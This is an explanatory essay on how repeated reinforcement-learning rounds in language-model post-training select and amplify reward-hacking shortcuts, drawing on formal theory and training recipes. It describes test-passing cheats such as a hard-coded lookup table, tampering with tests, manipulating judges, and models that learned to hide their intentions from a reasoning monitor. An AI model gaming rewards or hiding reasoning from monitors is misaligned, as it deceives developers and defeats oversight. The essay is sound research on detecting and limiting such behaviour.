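# How repeated training rounds find and amplify shortcuts to reward

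## The training pipeline, its reward signals, and the claim at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or a fragment of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, which covers everything afterwards, they turn this text predictor into an assistant, usually by having it imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model produces answers, some procedure scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often filter the resulting answers and use them to train the same model again, or its successor.

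Developers can't write down everything they want from an answer, so training relies on something measurable instead, such as a set of tests for a program or a second model's estimate of what people would prefer. Some answers score well without being good, and the algorithm treats them the same as good ones. Many researchers suspect that training settles on the easiest route to a high score, and that repeated training makes this worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that training pushes a model into the evaluator's blind spots because high scores are "computationally cheaper" there, and that the model and the evaluator then adapt to each other in ways that often keep the blind spots in place. This hypothesis combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

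### One recipe, stage by stage

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a good worked example because the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes who or what did the scoring at almost every stage. The model is no longer a leading one, but the training recipes of 2026 mostly use the same components in different arrangements.

The starting point was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained. In pretraining, a model scores better when it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in the text. This scoring does not favour a helpful answer over an unhelpful one.

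The next stage is instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers choose example responses and train the model to imitate them. DeepSeek took thousands of examples from R1-Zero, an earlier experiment that applied reinforcement learning (RL) directly to the base model, so RL had already shaped even these first examples. Scripts kept the responses with a correct final answer and a readable format, DeepSeek-V3 (the company's general chat model) tidied the writing, and human annotators checked the rewritten text.

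The next step is reinforcement learning (RL). The model being trained is now called a *policy*, which defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy, or one whole sequence of actions in a longer task. In this first RL stage, DeepSeek used only questions that fixed rules could score. This setup is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the automatic check is called the *verifier*. The verifier compared final answers to math problems with the known answers, and ran code against test cases. The reward also included a term that favored reasoning that stayed in one language.

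The word "verifiable" can suggest more certainty than the tests provide. The official tests for 7,655 competition problems were not public, so DeepSeek had its DeepSeek-V2.5 model write programs that generated candidate tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that known-correct solutions failed and kept those that caught known-wrong ones. The procedure was careful, but it still judged correctness on a sample of inputs proposed by a language model.

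For each question the policy produced 16 rollouts. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turned their rewards into an *advantage* for each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose passing earns 1, failing earns 0, and 4 of the 16 rollouts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The advantage does not depend on how a rollout passed. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the question contributes nothing.

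DeepSeek also applied a *KL penalty*, which discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy, as measured by the KL divergence. The penalty was small (a coefficient of 0.001), and every 400 steps the company replaced the reference with the latest policy. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but didn't keep it near its starting point.

After this stage, DeepSeek used the policy to generate training data. It sampled several responses to each of a large set of prompts and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Where no rule could determine correctness, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also filtered out responses with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code in the reasoning. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and translation, many of them from the data used to train DeepSeek-V3. It then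 fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, rather than the policy, on the combined set, so only the policy's filtered responses carried over from the first RL stage.

The last stage added questions with no checkable answer, and these need a *reward model*, a model that learns from preference judgements to score responses. In the classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a scoring function $r_\phi$ under which the preferred response tends to score higher. The policy $\pi_\theta$ then maximises

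$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. For helpfulness DeepSeek put a model in the place of the people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and the company kept 66,000 pairs on which the scores differed clearly, balancing the lengths of winners and losers. A separate safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each with a label of safe or unsafe. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, with the preference rewards switched on only for the final 400, a limit that DeepSeek attributes to the risk of reward hacking.

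### What passes from one round to the next

A *round* is one pass of collecting data, fitting or fixing the reward, and optimising the policy. Current training recipes contain many rounds. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, treats post-training as a cycle of RL, SFT and evaluation that restarts with users' feedback on each release. A shortcut can build up over rounds only through what one round passes to the next, which differs between recipes.

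Sometimes the weights carry over from one training stage to the next. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with eight stages in series (SFT, six RL stages, then RLHF), each of which continues from the previous checkpoint. The recipe does not add the model's own output to its SFT data. But several of the 17 public datasets in that data already contain responses from DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2, GPT-OSS and other models, so the model could have learned any habits present in those responses.

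Other developers discard the weights and keep the data, as DeepSeek did. *AuXSpec* (2026), on models that write formal specifications for programs, reports three rounds that each restart from the base model and train on a growing set of accepted outputs. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, describes returning to the clean pretraining checkpoint between two RL stages, with data that had to pass the same verifiable reward as in RL. Restarting gives less of a clean start when the filter and the reward are the same check, because any output that fooled the reward will also pass the filter. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also reports favouring questions on which the sampled answers agreed, which should remove lucky guesses but probably not a shortcut that the policy takes every time.

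A third channel is imitation of a teacher's probabilities. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained a student to match the next-token probabilities of several specialist teachers, initialized some new teachers from that student, and repeated the process once. The matching objective contains no pass-or-fail check.

The reward model can also carry over traits from earlier training. NVIDIA built the reward model for this recipe on the policy's own SFT checkpoint, so it may share the policy's blind spots. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes the same approach.

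Developers already arrange these stages with reward hacking in mind, but they disagree on how to do it. Chang and colleagues put the rewards that are hardest to game first and open-ended preference rewards last, to reduce the time spent optimising a gameable reward. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) cites reward hacking as a reason to train on all tasks at once instead of in separate stages. NVIDIA's later *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) recipe combines the two approaches, with one joint stage for verifiable tasks, a separate stage for software engineering, and RLHF at the end.

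### A program that passes its tests and is wrong

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The full rule is that years divisible by four are leap years, except century years not divisible by 400. The verifier runs four tests, which check that the function returns true for 1996 and 2024 and false for 2023 and 2025. One rollout implements the full rule, while another contains only the line `return year in (1996, 2024)`. Both pass all four tests and earn a reward of 1.

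The *intended goal* is what the developers want, here a function that is right for every year. The *proxy reward* is the score that training actually maximises, here passing the four tests. Wang and colleagues write the two as $r^*(x,y)$ and $\tilde r(x,y)$, and call the difference

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y)$$

the proxy gap. If a working function is worth 1 and a useless one 0, the gap is 0 for the full rule and −1 for the lookup table. Outside toy cases nobody can observe $r^*$, so experimenters measure a stand-in for it, the *true reward*.

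*Reward hacking* means gaining proxy reward in a way that fails the intended goal; "specification gaming" means nearly the same thing. A *shortcut* is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without doing the intended task and is easier to reach than one that does the task. The *hacked share* is the fraction of rewarded responses that are shortcuts. If three of the four passing rollouts in the GRPO example were lookup tables, the hacked share would be 0.75, and three of the four upward updates from that question would reinforce the shortcut. *Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises while true reward falls.

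A third rollout returns `year % 4 == 0`, which passes all four tests but is wrong about 1900. A human reviewer would call this a bug and the lookup table a cheat. The definitions above don't distinguish between them because both earn the same reward, but a reported count of "hacks" depends on whether it includes bugs like this one.

Chang and colleagues drop prompts that the policy already solves and, in most stages, prompts that it never solves, so that training concentrates on problems within reach. But the filter only counts passes, so it would keep a problem that the policy cannot solve but can sometimes pass by faking a solution.

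### Three claims

The suspicion that training finds and strengthens shortcuts includes at least three claims. The first, *selection*, is that training favours the easiest of the behaviours that earn reward. The second, *amplification*, is that this behaviour becomes more frequent within one training run. The third, *accumulation*, is that it becomes more frequent from one round, or one model generation, to the next.

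If lookup tables make up 2% of rollouts at the start of a run and 40% at the end, training has amplified them. This increase is not yet evidence of selection, because the policy may have been unable to write the correct function, leaving no correct solutions for training to reinforce. To show selection, an experimenter has to show that the policy could also have written a correct solution and that training still favoured the lookup tables.

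The developers could then repair the tests, restart from the base model and run a second round. If the rate of lookup tables returns to 2% and stays there, the first round amplified them but nothing accumulated across rounds. If the rate at the end of each round climbs, something accumulated, though not necessarily through inheritance from earlier models. A later model may be more capable and find loopholes that its predecessor missed, or its developers may have given it harder tasks. This problem constantly affects comparisons between model generations.

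### Four meanings of "cheap"

The selection claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies what "cheaper" means. Wang and colleagues describe high reward that is "computationally cheaper" to get, and elsewhere describe surface features that are easier to produce than better reasoning, which may or may not be the same thing. "Cheaper" could have at least four meanings here.

A behaviour can be easy for training to find because it is already likely under the starting policy. Reinforcement learning (RL) works on sampled rollouts, so it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on RL post-training, puts it. On this reading, training favours the shortcut because it appears early and often.

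A shortcut can be *simple to learn*, so that a few updates make it reliable. A model has to learn only one habit to copy expected outputs into a table, but many to write correct programs.

A shortcut can be *short to carry out*, meaning that it takes few tokens or actions. Shortness directly increases reward only when training penalizes length. DeepSeek's accuracy reward did not penalize length, although the cap of 32,768 tokens per rollout would have hurt very long attempts.

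Finally, it can be *usable on many different tasks*. The leap-year rule solves only one problem, while a trick that ends the test process early and makes it report success would earn reward on every problem with the same test harness.

These properties often occur together, so people conflate them, but a shortcut can have one without another. The early-exit trick is short and works almost everywhere, yet a starting policy may produce it once in a hundred thousand rollouts or never. The remedy depends on which property determines the shortcuts that training finds. If it is likelihood, developers should examine what the starting policy already does. If it is breadth of use, they should make sure that no single trick earns reward across the whole training set.

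### What could count as evidence

Formal theory can show that a mechanism is possible, or even unavoidable, under given assumptions about the policy, the reward and the update rule. It can't establish whether a real training run satisfies those assumptions.

In games and simulators, anyone can see what the agent did, as with the boat-racing agent that circled for points instead of finishing the course. But most such agents start from random weights, so they provide little evidence about shortcuts that training finds easily because a pretrained language model already produces them.

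Controlled experiments on language models come closer to testing the claim. In one design, researchers use a large reward model in place of human judgement and train policies against a weaker copy, so they can plot true reward over several rounds. The "true" reward then comes from a model with its own quirks. In another, they leave a known loophole in the tests and count how often the policy uses it. This works well for studying amplification, and also selection if an honest solution is within the policy's reach. But the researchers choose the loophole, and the result depends partly on how easy they make it to find. In a third design, they train a model on the output of one stage and look for the same behaviour in the next, which tests accumulation directly.

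Evidence about released models comes from developers' reports, such as OpenAI's account of the creature words in its models' answers, and from tests by outsiders. These can show that a behaviour occurs in practice, and sometimes that it increased between versions. Causes are harder to identify, because outsiders rarely see the reward or the training data, and developers change many things between versions.

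Experiments that change one thing at a time are the best hope of telling the mechanisms apart. An experimenter can change how often the starting policy produces the shortcut, or whether the next round inherits weights or only data, and check whether the shortcut's growth changes.

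## What theory says about optimising an imperfect reward, once and repeatedly

There are several exact theoretical answers to the question of how accurate a proxy reward must be for optimising it to be harmless. They differ mainly in which policies they compare. Most concern a single round of training, but extending them to several rounds takes only a few lines of algebra.

### When a proxy is unhackable

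Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a hackable reward. Let $J^*(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is *hackable* if the set of possible policies contains a pair $\pi, \pi'$ with

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi') < J^*(\pi)$$

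Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is *unhackable*, and increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

A proxy can leave out things that matter and still be unhackable. In one of their examples, a robot cleans a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

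That example assumes the robot picks a definite set of rooms. A language model assigns a probability to each response, which makes unhackability much harder to achieve. Suppose a policy can respond to the leap-year task from the previous section by writing the full rule, writing the lookup table, or writing something that fails the tests. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. If we compare only the three policies that always give one of these responses, the proxy never ranks two of them in the opposite order from the true reward, although it scores the rule and the table equally. But a policy that writes the full rule half the time and fails otherwise averages 0.5 on both rewards. Switching from this policy to one that always writes the table doubles the proxy reward and reduces the true reward to zero.

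Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost everywhere. Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an *open set*, roughly a policy together with all those whose action probabilities differ slightly from its own. If neither reward is constant on the set, the proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on average reward being a linear function of *visit counts*, the (discounted) number of times a policy takes each action in each situation. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the theorem from a more general theory and explains it geometrically. At any policy, each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

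The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a small margin of the best score and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so looking only at good policies doesn't help. But for a finite list of policies, there is always a non-constant unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this second result by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Along a line, a linear reward can only rise, fall or stay flat, so a proxy can't partly agree with the true reward.

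The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation with a length limit fits this if the state includes the whole text so far. The open-set condition is harder to meet, because a network with a fixed number of weights can reach only a slice of the possible policies, too thin to contain an open set. For infinite sets without an open subset, Skalse and colleagues give examples where the theorem's conclusion holds and others where it fails. So the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real language model, although the failure in the leap-year example doesn't depend on an open set.

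The definition is also very strict, as the paper acknowledges. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low score and a high true reward, even when training for the score would never lead to that policy. The paper's example is a robot that is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy is therefore "far from a guarantee of hacking", although an unhackable one guarantees that no hacking will occur.

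### The optimum under a KL penalty

In practice developers rarely maximise the proxy alone. The RLHF objective in the previous section subtracts a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

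Here $r$ is the reward used in training and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rewriting the objective in terms of $\pi^*$ gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for each prompt. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes the constant:

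$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Only the starting ratio and the difference in reward matter. Whether a response is short, simple to learn or usable on many tasks matters only if it affects one of these.

Suppose the reference policy writes the full leap-year rule 30% of the time, writes the lookup table 1% of the time and fails 69% of the time. With a very weak penalty, the optimal policy no longer fails, and it writes the rule about 97% of the time and the table about 3%. The table is now three times as common, so training has amplified it by the previous section's definition. But the table still makes up 1 in 31 passing responses, the same share as before, because it earns the same reward as the rule.

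The usual objective therefore doesn't imply that training will favour a shortcut over an honest solution that earns equal reward. For that to happen, either the shortcut must earn more on average, for example because honest attempts often fail, or the learning process must have some feature that the objective leaves out.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The formula also assumes that $Z(x)$, the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the reference policy, is finite. Rare but enormous rewards can make it infinite. This happens for every value of $\beta$ when the reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a level $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. No optimum then exists, because for any policy, another does better.

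*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as the sum of the true reward and an error. If the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. Such policies can be built by moving a tiny amount of probability onto the responses with the most extreme errors.

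An example shows why the penalty fails to prevent this. Suppose the probability of an error above $t$ is $t^{-3}$ (for $t$ above 1). Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto responses with errors above 1,000 adds at least about 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Moving only 0.001% onto responses with errors above one million adds the same 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The policy therefore has to change less for the same gain when the errors are more extreme. If the probability of an error above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, both changes would have a KL divergence of about 10 nats, so the penalty would discourage them.

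In the heavy-tailed case, almost every response is unchanged, so the true reward stays at roughly the reference policy's level. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By contrast, they prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

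They then tested which case applies to two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model followed a roughly normal distribution, which is light-tailed. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 in reward. They found no sign of the dangerous case in these reward models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can't rule out rare extreme errors.

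But policies do overoptimise against reward models, as Gao and colleagues had already found. If the errors are light-tailed, the likely explanation is that they aren't independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which scores are noisy for responses of middling quality but exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling responses with lucky errors, so quality stays middling however strongly one selects for score.

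This second problem matters more for shortcuts in code and mathematics. A pass-or-fail reward has no tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But in the leap-year example, the error is 1 for every lookup table and 0 for every other response. Because the error depends entirely on the kind of response, the result about independent errors does not apply.

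### Proxies that are good near the starting policy

Almost every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, so that definition can't separate dangerous proxies from tolerable ones. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) instead compare the optimised policy with a *base policy*, such as the model after instruction tuning. They require a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, which excludes scores that nobody would have chosen as a proxy. They call such a proxy hackable if some policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

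One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of the rest. Under ordinary driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy for commute time. The policy that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the motorway move freely but left those on the ramps at a standstill.

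The leap-year proxy is also hackable under this definition, even though its correlation with the true reward is about 0.98 under the base policy above (30% rule, 1% table, 69% failures). Always writing the table maximises the proxy but lowers the true reward from 0.30 to 0, so a high correlation doesn't make a proxy safe. Always writing the full rule also maximises the proxy, but the definition requires only one maximiser that lowers the true reward. Optimising a hackable proxy doesn't always produce hacking, since the KL-penalised optimum from the same base policy is 97% honest.

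Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves. If $\rho$ is the correlation under the base policy $\pi_0$, and $\Delta J^*$ and $\Delta\tilde J$ are the changes in true and proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy, then

$$\Delta J^* \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta\tilde J - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}\right)$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence is another measure of how far the policy has moved. For a single response, it is the average of $\pi/\pi_0 - 1$ under the new policy. In the leap-year example, the mostly honest policy has a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 2.2, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 1.2 standard deviations. The policy that only writes tables has a divergence of 99, and the bound allows a loss of up to 0.66, which is almost exactly the actual loss. Its KL divergence is only 4.6 nats, because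 KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. This is one reason Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising $\chi^2$ instead of KL.

In an RLHF experiment that used a large reward model to measure true reward, training without a penalty reduced true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.8, and with the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.9, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. The choice of penalty mattered more in tasks with many steps. In a simulator of insulin treatment, slightly lower doses at each step led to dangerous glucose levels, even though the policy's action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's. Penalising changes in the states and actions the policy visited improved on the base policy, but penalising changes in action probabilities did not. Models that act over many turns may similarly change their behaviour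 a lot even when the divergence per token is small.

### Several rounds with the same reward

Now suppose developers repeat the optimisation, with the last policy as the new reference each time. If the reward stays fixed and every round reaches its optimum, then

$$\pi_K \propto \pi_{K-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_{K-2}\,e^{2r/\beta} \propto \dots \propto \pi_0\,e^{Kr/\beta}$$

Since $Kr/\beta$ equals $r/(\beta/K)$, $K$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ have the same result as one round with penalty $\beta/K$.

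Suppose a shortcut makes up 1% of responses and gets a reward 1 higher than all other responses, as can happen when the policy can't yet solve the task as intended. With $\beta = 0.5$, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by $e^{2} \approx 7.39$.

| Round | Share of shortcuts | KL from previous policy (nats) | KL from original policy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | – | – |
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
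| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

Repetition is not needed to get this result, since a single round with a penalty of 0.125 would also end at 97%. But repetition makes the total change hard to notice for developers who check only the divergence within each round. None of the four rounds moves the policy more than 0.42 nats from that round's reference, yet the final policy is more than 4 nats from the original.

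Some training recipes work this way within a single run, as DeepSeek's did when it regularly replaced the reference. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, describe the same risk in image generators, where several methods gradually update the reference towards the current model. If the reference follows the model too closely, the model can keep drifting, which they say can amplify reward hacking.

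The arithmetic also shows what stops the growth. If the shortcut's reward advantage in round $k$ is $\Delta_k$, its odds after $K$ rounds are the original odds times

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta_1+\Delta_2+\dots+\Delta_K}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the developers correct the reward after round 2, when the shortcut is at 36%. If the correction only removes the shortcut's advantage, so that $\Delta_3 = 0$, the shortcut stays at 36%. To reverse the growth, the new reward has to be lower for the shortcut than for its alternatives. With a disadvantage of 1, the shortcut falls to 7% after one round and to 1% after two. Closing a loophole therefore doesn't train the behaviour out, at least as long as each round starts from the last policy.

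If every round instead measures its penalty from the original reference $\pi_0$, every round has the same optimum, and the shortcut never exceeds 7% however often the developers repeat the process. Zhu and colleagues penalise distance from both a moving reference and the fixed initial model. Solving this combined objective repeatedly raises the odds towards a ceiling of the original odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta_0}$, where $\beta_0$ is the strength of the fixed penalty. The moving penalty affects only how quickly the odds approach that ceiling. With both penalties at 0.5, the shortcut in the example reaches 2.7% after one round and 4.3% after two, and then levels off at 7%.

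### Filtering and imitation

A similar calculation works for training methods that pass filtered responses, rather than weights, from one round to the next. Suppose shortcuts pass the filter 95% of the time and honest attempts 50% of the time. If the next model reproduces the mix it was trained on, each round multiplies the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts by $0.95/0.50 = 1.9$. If there is one shortcut for every ten honest attempts at the start, the ratio rises to 0.19, 0.36, 0.69 and 1.3 over four rounds. Shortcuts go from 9% of attempts to 57%, even though no step compares a shortcut with an honest attempt.

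Restarting from the pretrained model doesn't prevent this, because the restarted model learns the ratio from the previous policy's data.

The calculation assumes that, from the filtered data, the new model more readily learns to try shortcuts than to solve the problems. If it learned to reproduce exactly the responses that passed, a second round on the same questions with the same test would remove nothing, and the ratio would stop changing after one round. The ratio keeps growing only if each round uses new questions on which honest attempts fail as often as before and shortcuts still work. If training also improves the model's honest work, the growth slows. At an honest pass rate of 80%, the factor is about 1.2 instead of 1.9.

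Harder problems have the opposite effect. When honest attempts pass only 5% of the time, the factor is 19, which turns a ratio of 1 to 10 into almost 2 to 1 in a single round. Developers who move to harder problems as the model improves could therefore keep the growth going.

A filter that detects shortcuts reverses the process. If it passes 5% of shortcuts and 50% of honest attempts, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts falls tenfold in one round. The filter must use information that the original reward doesn't, such as hidden tests or a reader's review of the code.

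### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

So far the reward has either stayed fixed or changed as the developers chose. The *Proxy Compression Hypothesis*, which Wang and colleagues of the Fudan NLP Group proposed in April 2026, is partly about how the reward changes in response to the policy. It attributes reward hacking to three interacting forces: objective compression, optimization amplification and evaluator–policy co-adaptation.

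Compression starts from a set of features $z$ that determine how good a response is, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator reduces them to a score, $e(x,y) = C(z;x,y)$, where $C$ is a "compression operator". Because $C$ discards information, very different responses can get the same score. Wang and colleagues call a set of such responses an equivalence class, and their example contains a valid proof and a completely fabricated one. The full leap-year rule and the lookup table are another pair with the same score. The previous section covered the other two forces. Optimisation favours the members of a class that are easiest to produce, and the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other as developers retrain them.

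Wang and colleagues use the hypothesis to sort reward hacks into four levels: exploiting surface features such as length, fabricating reasoning, manipulating the judge, and tampering with the environment, for example by rewriting the tests. This is a useful way to organise a large literature, but it is less clear whether the hypothesis also predicts anything.

Compression alone doesn't predict that bad responses take over. Under the KL-penalised optimum, responses with equal scores keep their starting ratio, so an equivalence class that starts with 30 honest solutions for every shortcut keeps that ratio. The prediction therefore depends on the claim about cost, but Wang and colleagues don't say which of the previous section's four meanings of "cheap" they intend. Without a fixed meaning, whichever shortcut spreads can be called the cheap one afterwards. Someone could test the claim by choosing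 one meaning in advance and checking whether cheaper responses become more common relative to more expensive ones with the same score.

The hypothesis also implies that a more detailed reward should reduce hacking at a given amount of optimisation. This is testable, but Wang and colleagues mostly support it by classifying existing remedies as ways to reduce compression. A more detailed reward can also introduce new errors. Those remedies include reward models that score each step of an argument, yet the survey also cites Zheng and colleagues' finding that such models prefer longer steps even when the logic is the same.

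Co-adaptation is the most interesting part for repeated training because it concerns how the advantages $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ change from round to round. Retraining the evaluator on the policy's latest responses could reveal a shortcut and make its advantage negative. If the people or models who label those responses are also misled by the shortcut, retraining could instead preserve or increase the advantage. Wang and colleagues warn that co-adaptation often stabilises blind spots, but they also recommend updating the evaluator alongside the policy as a remedy, so almost any result would be consistent with the two statements together.

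The theory suggests that updating the evaluator should help when the process includes outside information, such as new human preferences, or an evaluator trained specifically against the policy's exploits. A closed loop, in which a model learns from its own judgements, should drift towards shared errors. One could test this by running the same rounds with and without outside labels.

The evidence cited in the survey covers only part of the hypothesis. In work by Baker and colleagues, models trained against a monitor that read their reasoning learned to hide their intentions while still exploiting the task. The policy adapted to its evaluator there, without the evaluator drifting towards the policy. The survey also cites Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining the reward model slows overoptimisation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that blind spots usually stabilise. For now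 the hypothesis is mainly a classification, with a few claims that researchers could make precise enough to test.

### Optima and actual training runs

The KL formula and the results for repeated rounds describe the policy that would maximise an objective, but training may never reach that policy. Suppose shortcut A initially appears in 1% of responses and earns a reward of 1, while shortcut B appears in one response in a million and earns 1.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, B is about twice as common as A at the optimum. But A initially appears 10,000 times as often as B, so it could dominate before B has appeared at all.

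We also can't tell from the optimum how long training takes to reach it. DeepSeek's penalty in its first RL stage was 0.001. At the optimum, this would multiply the odds of a response with a reward advantage of 1 by $e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. A penalty this weak hardly restricts where the policy can go, so the policy at the point where the developers stop depends on the number of steps, the sampling and the update rule. The calculation for $K$ rounds has the same weakness, because it assumes that each round reaches its optimum.

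Skalse and colleagues recommend that future work consider how likely training is to encounter each policy. Kwa and colleagues similarly note that their theorem proves only that policies with high proxy reward, low KL divergence and no gain in true reward exist. Whether training arrives at one depends on the learning dynamics.

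## Why learning settles on the behaviour that is easiest to reach

At the optimum of the usual training objective, a shortcut and an honest solution with equal rewards appear in the same proportions as before training. But training approaches an optimum in small steps, which can change the proportions a great deal even when the reward doesn't favour the shortcut.

### How a policy-gradient step works

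Let $J(\theta)$ be the average reward of a policy with parameters $\theta$. Policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, raise it by following its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make response $y$ more likely. The algorithm samples some responses, multiplies each one's direction by its reward (in practice, its advantage), and moves the parameters along the average.

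A response that the policy doesn't sample contributes nothing to this average. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates how often sampling misses rare successes. If one response in 10,000 succeeds and the algorithm draws 128 responses to each question, about 98.7% of these groups contain no success and produce no update.

How often a response appears also matters. Each parameter update averages over samples, so a response that appears four times as often contributes to the update four times as often.

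### Three responses, two of them rewarded

Suppose a policy has three possible responses to a prompt. It fails 90% of the time, takes a shortcut 8% of the time and answers correctly 2% of the time. The shortcut and the correct answer both earn a reward of 1. The policy is a *softmax*, which means each response $j$ has an adjustable number $\theta_j$, called a logit, and a probability proportional to $e^{\theta_j}$.

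Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse this kind of policy under exact gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. Write $H$ for the shortcut (the "hack"), $G$ for the correct answer, $N$ for the failure, and $p = p_H + p_G$ for the share of responses that earn reward. The logits then change at the rates

$$\dot\theta_H = p_H(1-p), \qquad \dot\theta_G = p_G(1-p), \qquad \dot\theta_N = -p(1-p)$$

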